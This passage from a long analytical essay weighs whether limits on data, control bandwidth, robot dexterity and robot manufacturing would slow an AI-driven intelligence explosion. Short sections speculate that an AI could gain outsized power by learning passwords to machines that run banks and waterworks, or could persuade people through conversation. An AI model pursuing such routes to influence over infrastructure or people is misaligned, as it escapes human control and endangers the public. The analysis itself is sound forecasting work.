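The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used similar figures to argue that text alone won't produce human-level intelligence. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He assumed that each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries ten bytes a second, so the child would have received about 10¹⁵ bytes in that time. That was roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. In later talks he assumed about one byte a second per fibre and a larger training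 set, and the totals for the child and the model were then about equal, at 10¹⁴ bytes.

A conclusion that can change fiftyfold with such assumptions is weak evidence, and raw bytes are a poor measure of learning. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who watches a carpenter. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, but streaming services compress it to around 5 million with little visible loss, because most pixels barely change from one frame to the next. LeCun would reply that video still contains much that people never write down, such as how a towel folds when someone picks it up by one corner. That is a good reason to train a household robot on video, but a weaker reason to think that every intelligent system needs vast visual input, since children born blind receive almost none and still learn to reason.

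Writers of text have already picked out what they think matters. The sentence "sodium bursts into flame in water" contains fewer than 300 bits even at eight bits per character. A video of the same event might contain billions, and someone who watched it without knowing any chemistry might wrongly conclude that the fire depended on the lump's grey colour or the bowl.

### What it takes to control something

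The bandwidth premise is more plausible when it concerns control, because to hold something steady, an AI has to respond to whatever disturbs it. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed the general rule, which he called the law of requisite variety, in the 1950s and applied it to complex systems in a 1958 article, reprinted as *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (1991). Variety is the number of different states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number, in bits.

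Suppose a greenhouse faces eight kinds of weather (3 bits) and its heater has two settings (1 bit). If the same setting always leads to different temperatures in different weather, the gardener can at best reduce eight possible temperatures to four (2 bits). In general,

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in whatever one is trying to keep steady. K stands for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without a response. If thick walls absorb one bit of the weather's variety, only two temperatures remain.

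One can't easily base the bandwidth premise on Ashby's law. People often quote the law without K, as a rule that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. That would be close to a proportional law, since an AI facing twice as many bits of disturbance would need twice as many bits of response. But Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn warn in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* that this version doesn't hold in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

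Two physicists proved a related result about observation. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure disorder by entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which state a system is in. They compare a controller that acts without looking (open-loop) with one that looks first (closed-loop), and show that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left side is the entropy removed by a controller that observes the system. ΔH_open is the most entropy that any controller could remove without observing the system, and I(X; C) is the information the observing controller has about the system's state. Each bit it observes therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

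For example, a coin under a cup that is equally likely to be heads or tails has one bit of entropy. A person can only leave it alone or turn it over, and neither action reduces the entropy if she can't see the coin. If she looks, she learns one bit and can make sure the coin ends up heads, which removes one bit of entropy.

The bound limits how much observation can improve control, but it allows for actions that work without observation. Someone who wants to keep a ball in the middle of a flat tray has to watch it constantly and keep tilting the tray. If she puts the ball in a bowl instead, it rolls to the middle by itself and she doesn't need to watch it. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative. Thinking of the bowl removes the need for a steady flow of information, and an intelligent machine might be very good at finding such ideas.

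One observed bit can also give an AI more than one extra bit of influence. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a machine that will carry out any instruction of up to a million bits. A single random guess has about one chance in a quadrillion of working, so a person who guesses once can expect to send about a billionth of a bit, while a person who knows the password can send the full million. This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measure how much disorder is removed. Without the password, the machine reliably does nothing, so there is no disorder to remove. Knowing the password instead greatly increases the number of outcomes a person can choose between.

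A password is powerful only because somebody has built a machine that responds to it, and the user also has to know what the machine does. But banks and waterworks already run on such machines, so an AI that learned the right password, only a few bytes long, could have effects far out of proportion to the amount of information passing through its own channel.

Stored knowledge can also reduce the number of bits a command needs. billjackson7 describes a robot that has to put ten objects on chosen squares of an eight-by-eight grid. Each position takes six bits to specify, so sending all ten takes 60 seconds at one bit per second. If vibration moves the objects off their squares within ten seconds, the robot can never finish, however intelligent its controller is. If the objects are identical, 38 bits are enough to specify which squares to fill. If the robot has stored two complete patterns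 and can place the objects by itself, the controller needs only one bit to choose between them.

billjackson7 uses the same reasoning to doubt that an AI could control people "hypnotically" through conversation. A conversation carries at most a few hundred bits per second each way, while a person's mind keeps changing for hours or days, partly because friends tell them to stop. That seems right about detailed control of somebody's thoughts. But a persuader rarely needs it, since a person who hears "the building is on fire" already knows how to find the stairs.

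### Where proportionality is most plausible

Only some facts can be deduced from others. A pupil who learns the rules of multiplication can work out the product of any two numbers, but someone who memorises half of a telephone directory still knows nothing about the other half. Where the world resembles the directory, knowing twice as much requires observing twice as much. Even then, the number of bits may be small. A million random seven-digit telephone numbers contain about 23 million bits, which an eye sends to the brain in just over two seconds, so the hard part is finding out who has which number.

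Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, come closest to requiring that information grow in strict proportion to intelligence. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and could therefore calculate the whole future. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* examines whether enough intelligence would bring anyone close to that, and concludes that ability has a ceiling in some domains. Chaos is one reason to expect such a ceiling, because no sensor has unlimited precision.

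If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by about a week, and each further week would take another tenfold improvement. Each tenfold improvement adds about 3.3 bits to every measurement, so the length of the forecast would grow in proportion to the extra bits. In the real atmosphere the gain is probably smaller, because errors grow faster at smaller scales, and many meteorologists put the limit for daily forecasts at about two weeks. Even so, forecasters had not been getting all they could from their data. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures tested, starting from much the same observations.

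Touchette and Lloyd derive a minimum rate of observation for controlling a chaotic system. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast small errors grow, in bits per step, so it is 1 if they double at each step. If every available action lets errors grow, a controller must receive at least as many bits per step as the smallest exponent it can choose in order to hold the system near a chosen state. Holding a hundred independent systems takes a hundred times as many bits as holding one. The information required therefore grows in proportion to the number of systems, not to the controller's intelligence. The minimum doesn't apply if the controller can find an action that makes errors shrink.

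In living cells, the number of signals needed for more precise control can rise even faster. A cell has to keep the number of molecules of a protein roughly steady even though they form and break up at random, and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes how the number of signals inside the cell limits how well it can do this. Ioannis Lestas and colleagues showed in 2010 that the smallest possible fluctuation falls only with the fourth root of the number of signals, so halving it takes at least 16 times as many signals. A device that regulated the cell through similar signals would face the same kind of limit.

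Biology also contains many details that look unrelated, like entries in a directory. People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which form about 200 million pairs. If the effect of switching off one pair gave no clue to the effect of switching off another, biologists would need 200 million separate results. But genes that take part in the same process often behave alike, and AlphaFold could predict so many protein shapes because related proteins share patterns. Nobody knows how much of the remaining detail follows patterns that a better reasoner could find. This can't be settled in advance, because details that follow an unnoticed pattern look the same as details that follow none.

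In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American children at age 15, such as their school grades and whether their families had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. Their best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than those of a simple formula that used four of those pieces.

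Today's AI might do somewhat better with the same records, but the result suggests that neither clever methods nor a large quantity of data is enough. Thousands of extra facts about each child added very little, probably because few of them bore on what happened next. If a girl's grades collapsed at 15 because her best friend had died that spring, nobody could have predicted it from a questionnaire completed when she was nine.

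## How well robots can sense and handle things

An AI would need robots to make new observations without relying on people. According to the build-time premise, suitable sensors and effectors take decades to build and integrate. One reason might be that factories can't make robots fast enough. Another might be that robots can't handle objects well enough, since even a million of them would be of little use if none could reliably do tasks such as unscrewing a bottle.

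### Grip, slip and touch

A hand that lifts a glass between two fingers depends on friction. If each finger presses with force N, and μ is the coefficient of friction, the fingers can support a weight of up to 2μN. A glass of water with a mass of 300 grams weighs about 3 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each finger must press with about 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each finger must press with about 7.5 newtons. A robot can't always squeeze hard, because the force that holds a wet glass would crush a paper cup.

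People rarely know μ in advance, so they grip a little harder than necessary. When they feel the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, they tighten their fingers within about a tenth of a second. A camera is much worse at detecting slip because the fingers hide the place where they touch the glass.

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) describes two films from a Swedish laboratory that studies touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the task takes her four times as long. She fumbles in the box and fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, although she can still see the matches and feel the rest of her hand.

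A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares this with one robot hand that has 17 touch sensors and another that has 94. Robot hands are also weaker. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand, a well-known five-fingered design, could carry 4.

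Counting sensors exaggerates the gap a little, because some experimental fingertips use a small camera behind a soft gel to measure how the gel deforms at thousands of points. But few working robots have anything like this. Most still use two flat fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

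### Motors and gears

Much of the weakness comes from the motors. An electric motor works best when it spins fast with little turning force, but a finger has to move slowly and press hard, so engineers put a gearbox between them. A gearbox that slows the motor a hundredfold multiplies its turning force by nearly a hundred. It also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the finger, by a hundred squared, or 10,000. The finger is then slow to give way when it bumps into something, and friction in the gears hides the small forces that would reveal the contact.

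Motors also get hot. Their turning force is roughly proportional to the current, but the heat is proportional to the square of the current, so twice the force means four times the heat. A motor holding a heavy bag in place does no mechanical work, so all the power it uses turns into heat. According to Inference Magazine, motors also scale down very poorly, which is a particular problem for fingers.

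A more intelligent controller could work around some of these limits. It could rest the robot's elbow on the bench, carry the bag close to the body, or learn how much friction to expect from each gear. But it couldn't make a motor stronger or give a bare metal finger a sense of touch. Those improvements require new parts, and Inference Magazine describes several that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is paying researchers to develop. One group wants to replace the gearbox with an arrangement of magnets. Another is working on a rubbery muscle that contracts when a current runs through it, though it still needs a very high voltage.

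Inference Magazine expects powerful AI to help choose materials and decide where to put sensors, but not to replace physical tests, because a simulation is a poor substitute for a month of hard use. This is a good reason to expect a delay, but not necessarily a long one. If a new hand needed twenty successive versions, each taking two months to make and one month to test, the work would take five years, or less if engineers tried several versions at once. It would take decades only if the hand needed many more versions, or if important faults appeared only after years of use.

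Current robot hardware can also do more than current software makes it do. A reader of the article pointed out that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and argued that an AI produced by an intelligence explosion should do at least as well. Surgeons have operated through the da Vinci robot for more than twenty years, although most versions gave them no sense of touch. They have good light and assistants beside the patient, and they already know what tissue feels like. Such cases still suggest that poor control has kept robots out of many jobs that their hardware could do.

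### The shortage of data

Brooks doubts control will improve quickly, because robots lack the right data to learn from. He argues that earlier successes in machine learning relied on work people had already done for other reasons. Telephone engineers, for example, had found out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech, and speech-recognition programs learned from sound processed in similar ways. LLMs learned from writing, which already divides language into symbols. But nobody has an established way to record, store and play back touch. In 2025, the robot makers Figure and Tesla were planning to teach robots dexterity with videos of human hands. Brooks thinks robots can't become dexterous from videos alone, because the videos leave out what the hands feel.

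A commenter objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk and that factory jobs require very different dexterity from hers. Many workers have to reach into a space they can't see, recognise an object by feel and pull it out.

Brooks thinks the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He also calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect, within decades, humanoids that can do people's manual jobs as well as people do for less money. That standard is much higher than the build-time premise requires, because an AI could use robots of any shape and rearrange the work to suit them. Figure has also begun to correct the fault Brooks complained about. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, its control program now uses touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the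 palms.

Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large AI models. Text alone can take nearly that long. Fifteen trillion tokens, the pieces of words that LLMs process, come to roughly 11 trillion words, which someone reading 240 words a minute without a break would finish in about 89,000 years. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movements, and the largest such collection Goldberg knew of covered about one year.

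Goldberg writes that at that rate of collection, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot with as much data as ChatGPT. He is illustrating the limits of current methods, not predicting a date, and he expects general-purpose robots eventually. If the amount of robot data doubled every year, it would grow 100,000-fold in about 17 years, and if it doubled every six months, in a little over eight. Robots may also need much less data than LLMs. A four-year-old can stack cups and pull on a sock after being awake for less than two years in total, though with a brain that evolved for such tasks.

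Goldberg doubts that online video or simulation can fill the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but extracting precise three-dimensional movements from flat pictures is very hard. Simulators work well for robots that walk or fly, but they are unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

He prefers to collect data from robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years from package-sorting robots. That is far more than the one-year collection he describes, but it all comes from a narrow range of tasks.

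### Demonstrations, videos and simulators

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and produces motor commands. The model learns mostly from recordings of people steering robots through tasks. When Physical Intelligence announced one such model in *π0.5* (2025), it said the biggest challenge was doing even a simple task correctly in a new place, rather than agility or dexterity.

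Videos of people at work are cheaper to collect than recordings of robots. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes EgoScale, a project that trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person human video. The researchers added about 50 hours of human data from a camera setup that matched the robot's, and only about four hours of data from the robot itself. Task completion rose from 30 per cent with 1,000 hours of human video to 71 per cent with 20,000, a gain of nine to ten percentage points per doubling. Nobody knows how far that trend continues, or how much it depends on the robot's hand moving very much like a human one.

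The EgoScale videos would take 2.4 years to watch without a break. A newer company, Nature Will (2026), claims to have trained its model on more than a million hours of such video, or about 114 years. That is about a thousandth of Goldberg's target, and the videos contain no motor commands for a robot.

Figure trained robots on human behaviour, then tested them in 30 homes around San Francisco that they had never entered. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to a Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). The same robot with the same task data succeeded in only 9 per cent of trials without earlier training on Figure's large collection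 of human behaviour.

These are a company's own results, though the evaluation was blind. They make it hard to argue that video of people teaches robots almost nothing useful. But tasks with beds and towels tolerate small errors, such as a fold that is two centimetres off, so the tests are weak evidence about how well robots can do the precise, touch-dependent work that Brooks has in mind.

Simulation has also become more useful than Goldberg's account suggests. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that trained only in simulation and then controlled a real two-armed robot of a kind it had never trained on. It had to push three blocks into line with a set square, or lift an object ten centimetres. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the same model without this training succeeded in none.

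A simulator that is good enough for practice can still predict real results poorly. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared real and simulated robot arms on the same tasks. With unfamiliar objects of familiar kinds, the real arm succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the simulated one 41 per cent. Simulated and real outcomes matched on only 62 per cent of individual attempts. An engineer who used that simulator to test a new gripper would often get the wrong answer, so she would still need the real gripper.

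Other researchers train world-action models, which learn to predict what the camera will see next as well as how to move. The results so far are uneven. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of about 10 per cent on RoboDojo, a hard set of simulated tasks for two arms, which was still higher than π0.5's.

### General AI models at the controls

The most surprising results come from AI models not built for robots. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple used software they call AMP1 to connect Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and three cameras. The model looks at the images, writes code to move the arm, then looks again and corrects itself. The researchers gave it no demonstrations and no ready-made skills such as grasping. They compared it with π0.5 and with FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model, on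 twelve tasks, with nine trials per task. This table shows five of the tasks and the total.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 | AMP1's average time when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 | 182 seconds |
| Put every tool except the hammer in a bin | 3/9 | 2/9 | 9/9 | 403 seconds |
| Pour blue cubes onto a plate | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 | 235 seconds |
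| Nest cups inside the largest cup | 1/9 | 3/9 | 9/9 | 262 seconds |
| Push four cubes into a row with a spatula | 0/9 | 0/9 | 9/9 | 601 seconds |
| All twelve tasks | 30/108 | 49/108 | 104/108 | 280 seconds |

The comparison makes AMP1 look somewhat better than it is, because AMP1 could recover when a collision stopped the arm, whereas such a collision ended the trial for either of the other two systems. But its methods were impressive. When a book lay flat on a table and the gripper couldn't grasp it, the model pushed the book to the edge, where part of the cover stuck out.

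Bagherieh and colleagues also tried different AI models with the same software on 120 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35 per cent of the time, and Opus 5.5, released about ten months later, 83 per cent. The simulated robot was the same, so the whole gain came from the AI model. For tasks like these, the AI's general intelligence seems to have limited performance much more than the hand did, and robot data was less necessary than Goldberg's comparison implies.

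AMP1 is slow. The arm stood still for three-quarters of the time while the model was thinking, and the banana task took three minutes, compared with 26 seconds for π0.5. Bagherieh and colleagues say the method isn't yet practical. But the delay is largely a software problem. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports an experiment in which new control software let a version of OpenAI's Astra model send several commands without stopping to think after each one. The median time to stand three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the success rate rose from 50% to 100%.

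A robot can stop to think before picking up a cube, but not before catching a falling glass. In a simulated test described in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), AI models safely completed difficult routes in about 20 per cent of attempts when the simulation paused for them to think, and in less than 1 per cent when it kept running.

Robot fingers are also still hard to control. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis put nine leading AI models in control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. According to Laurente-Ticong, the models easily steered it around a warehouse, but they placed only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials and never got any laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms.

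### From a successful trial to a day's work

Epoch AI points out in a review of the field that most robot demonstrations involve one task in one setting, which engineers have specially trained the robot to handle. The tests by Figure and Apple are better evidence because the homes or tasks were new to the robots. But neither shows that a robot can work all day unsupervised.

A robot that did 50 jobs a day with a 96 per cent success rate would have a faultless day less than one time in seven. To have a 95 per cent chance of a faultless day, it would need to succeed at about 999 jobs in 1,000. Some failures also do more harm than others. A robot can pick up a cube that misses the bowl, but if it drops a flask of cells, it may destroy weeks of growth.

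Some robots already do useful work because people have made the job easy for them. Ambi's machines sort packages on their own, but they drop one a few times an hour and a person helps out. At a BMW factory, an earlier Figure humanoid loaded sheet-metal parts for welding and helped make more than 30,000 cars in ten months, according to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*. Even this single task in a controlled setting exposed weaknesses that a short demonstration might have missed, such as the electronics in the forearm and wrist, which Figure redesigned for its next robot, according to Sacra's company profile *Figure AI*.

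Speed may matter less than reliability. Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but notes that a robot can work 20 hours a day. A robot that takes all night to clean a laboratory is still useful if the work is done by morning and nothing is broken.

This evidence makes "decades" look too long for moving ordinary solid objects with a simple gripper, since success rates more than doubled within a year without any change to the robot. It bears much less on work that depends on touch, such as threading a thin tube into a vein, because the successful systems mostly didn't do such work. Brooks may be right that touch-dependent skill is more than ten years away at the present pace. But his forecast doesn't account for AI greatly increasing the number of good researchers working on the problem, as an intelligence explosion is supposed to do.

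Heylighen's examples of robots in 2012 were lawn mowers and vacuum cleaners, neither of which has to grasp anything. A vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair can turn and try another way. Robots have advanced a lot in the 14 years since and can now make a bed in a home they have never seen, but the vacuum cleaner is still the one that people leave running while they are out. Its designers succeeded partly by choosing a job that needs no hands. Automated laboratories also keep the handling simple. The robot arms that ran GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo repeatedly carried the same standard plate. An AI that mainly needed experimental results could request more benches like that one without waiting for a robot that can find keys at the bottom of a bag.

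## How fast robots could be built in large numbers

Even if engineers finished a robot tomorrow that could do most manual work, an AI that needed a million of them would have to wait for factories to make them. This manufacturing delay is the other half of the build-time premise. It is easier to examine than dexterity because its length depends mainly on how long the stock of robots takes to double.

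### The robots that already exist

Factories around the world were using 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the latest count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed slightly more than 600,000 during the year, 59 per cent of them in China. Since the stock grew by only about 400,000, roughly 200,000 older robots must have gone out of use. Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat a job such as welding. The IFR counts service robots separately. Businesses bought almost 250,000 of those in 2025, nearly half for moving goods.

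Humanoid robots are still rare. The research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 installed in 2025, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). It counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and expected over 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Other firms' totals differ somewhat. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments* (2026) cites a count of 19,100 for the same six months and a forecast of 60,000 for the year. The IDC figures in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) imply a half-year total of more than 24,000.

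The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that humanoid robot production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. Denain and Rivière call this trend anomalous because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robot arms, a much older industry, took about eight years to double.

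### Counting the doublings

A billion robots would be about one for every eight people. Reaching that number from 5 million requires 200-fold growth, or about 7.6 doublings (log₂ 200), so the wait is about 7.6 times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Years from 5 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Industrial robots' 9 per cent growth in 2025 | 61 |
| 6 years | Forethought's figure for the most recent doubling of all robots | 46 |
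| 2 years | Recent growth of solar panels and electric cars | 15 |
| 1 year | Forethought's rough estimate once robots make robots | 7.6 |
| 6 months | Recent growth of humanoid production | 3.8 |

The wait is twenty years or more only if the doubling time averages at least 2.6 years. The size of the target matters much less, since 10 billion robots would take only 3.3 more doublings than 1 billion. The starting stock matters a bit more than the target. An arm that welds car doors can't move to a laboratory bench, so perhaps only humanoids should count, and there may be about 70,000 of those by the end of 2026. Reaching a billion from there takes nearly 14 doublings, or about 14 years if each takes one year. Starting with about 70 times fewer robots therefore slightly less than doubles the wait, while cutting the doubling time from six years to six months divides it by twelve.

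Denain and Rivière calculate that the present trend would lead to about 75 million humanoids in 2031, though they regard this as very speculative. The research firm Omdia expects shipments of just over 1.12 million that year, according to ITHome's *Omdia：2031 年人形机器人出货量将超 112 万台*. Both start from about 15,000 humanoids in 2025. The first figure is 67 times the second because it assumes a doubling time of six months, while Omdia's forecast implies one of nearly a year.

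The table slightly understates how hard rapid growth would be. Installations in 2025 were about an eighth of the stock, so factories would have to make about eight times as many robots to double the stock in a year. If they instead doubled their output each year, starting from 600,000 robots, the stock would pass a billion in the tenth year rather than the eighth.

### Robots that make robots

Today, more factories help little without more people to work in them, and raising a worker takes about twenty years. Forethought expects this limit to disappear once robots can make robots. One machine would cut gears, another would assemble the tools that cut gears, and others would pour the factory's foundations. The robots would need to be able to reproduce the whole collection together, but no single robot would have to copy itself. Human workers directed by AI would help build the early robot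 factories.

Forethought estimates the length of the first doubling partly from how long existing factories take to produce their own value. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, so if all of that value had gone into new buildings and equipment, their capital would have doubled in about two years. Forethought thinks better direction by AI could make this two to four times as fast.

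The other way is to ask how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much, and Forethought doubles that on the assumption that AI would direct the robot as well as the best workers direct themselves. The robot would then do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this to between one and two years, because the robots would have to pay for new factories quickly and hurried construction is expensive. It then lowers the figure to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are now part of a robot's cost.

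I'd be wary of both calculations' precision, since they turn prices into speeds.

The $40,000 wage reflects a scarcity of human workers, and millions of robots doing the same manual work would push it down. Forethought's conclusions also vary, from "about 1 year or less" in one place to "a few years" in another. At three years per doubling, building a billion robots would take 23 years, so the build-time premise could be true under the looser wording.

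Outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the returns would attract so much money that the only limit, at least at first, would be how fast anyone could build robots.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more careful estimate from input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. A simple example of the method is an economy with only one kind of machine, where each dollar's worth of machines produces another dollar's worth a year, and 30 cents of that goes on materials and worn-out parts. The remaining 70 cents is new machines, so if each one starts work immediately, the stock doubles in about a year. Binder does the equivalent for 402 industries, using the mathematician John von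 Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

With American production methods of 2017 and no human labour, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once Binder allows for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. The calculation requires no new inventions except AI that can do all human cognitive work and operate machinery as well as people can.

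Those rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of robots and their suppliers. The present economy would have to be converted first, and Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Robot output would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is extremely fast for an industry, but a billion robots would still be some way off.

### Learning curves and very small machines

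Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, expects the cost of a humanoid to fall from $100,000 to under $10,000. He assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20 per cent, as happened with solar energy. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 10.3 doublings (log 0.1 / log 0.8), which would raise production from his figure of 10,000 robots a year to about 13 million.

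Forethought reasons that if robots become half as hard to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Based on the record of other industries, it expects this to happen with every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles with every three doublings, the stock grows from 5 million to a billion in four years, compared with 7.6 years at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubles with every five doublings instead, it takes five years.

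These curves measure cost, though, and robots that become cheaper to make don't always become faster to make. For example, lowering the cost of a factory doesn't make its concrete set faster. Forethought also warns that one type of equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back all the rest.

In the last stage Forethought describes, very small machines that build copies of themselves replace factories. Small things have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can take in materials faster, and some bacteria double in hours. Forethought thinks bacteria may be too simple to be a good comparison, so it looks at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

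However, a fruit fly starts with ripe fruit, which already contains the sugar and protein it needs, while machines that had to make steel and computer chips would start with ore and sand. The comparison shows that physics allows complicated things to multiply quickly, but not how long it would take to design a machine that could do so and also build a factory.

### How quickly production has risen before

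Denain and Rivière looked for cases where a sudden need made countries produce far more of a complicated product. This table gives their figures for how much output multiplied each year before and after the change, and the doubling time implied by the later figure.

| Product | Before | After | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
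| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière calculate that a similar increase would give established kinds of robot a doubling time of 10 to 16 months, and four-legged robots one of 5 to 8 months. They assume that ordinary human managers and workers do all the work, so these doubling times don't depend on robots making robots.

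The rapid wartime growth did not last. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year, but output rose by only about 12 per cent in the last of those years. Car companies had already switched their plants and workers to war production, which they could do only once. Four doublings would take the world from 5 million robots to 80 million, and reaching a billion would take almost four more.

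In the discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws a bolder conclusion in reply to *How quickly could robots scale up*. He thinks a wartime effort might raise humanoid production about tenfold a year, and guesses that with superintelligent AI in charge, production would reach a billion a year within about a year. As evidence that better management can overcome bottlenecks, he says SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin. But going from 50,000 humanoids a year to a billion takes more than 14 doublings. Each would have to take less than four weeks to fit into one year, which is far more than a fivefold improvement on anything in the table.

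### Factories, parts and power

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for building a robot factory urgently in China, while most Western countries need two years or more. Converting a Western car plant might take six to ten months.

By one estimate, a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot of floor space. Making ten million robots a year would need about 110 million square feet, or some twenty factories as big as Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. The car industry, by comparison, already employs millions.

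Todd's forecast is a hundred times larger. He thinks companies could make a billion humanoids a year within five years, mainly by converting car factories, because a humanoid contains much less material than a car. But Denain and Rivière find that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, almost the same as their figure for humanoids. The world makes around 90 million vehicles a year, so converting every car factory would yield about 80 million robots a year. Production lines would have to be twelve times as dense to reach a billion.

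Most parts aren't scarce. Factories make 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year. Precision gearboxes are the tightest limit. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, which caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry gets any. Motors would become a limit at about 4.5 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox production to at least quadruple by 2030 and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand soared. But robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many gearboxes each, so the difficulty of making good hands could also slow production.

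If robots became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to soar, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. If production reached 10 million a year by then and doubled annually, the total number built would pass a billion in early 2037, about nine years after the robots became good enough.

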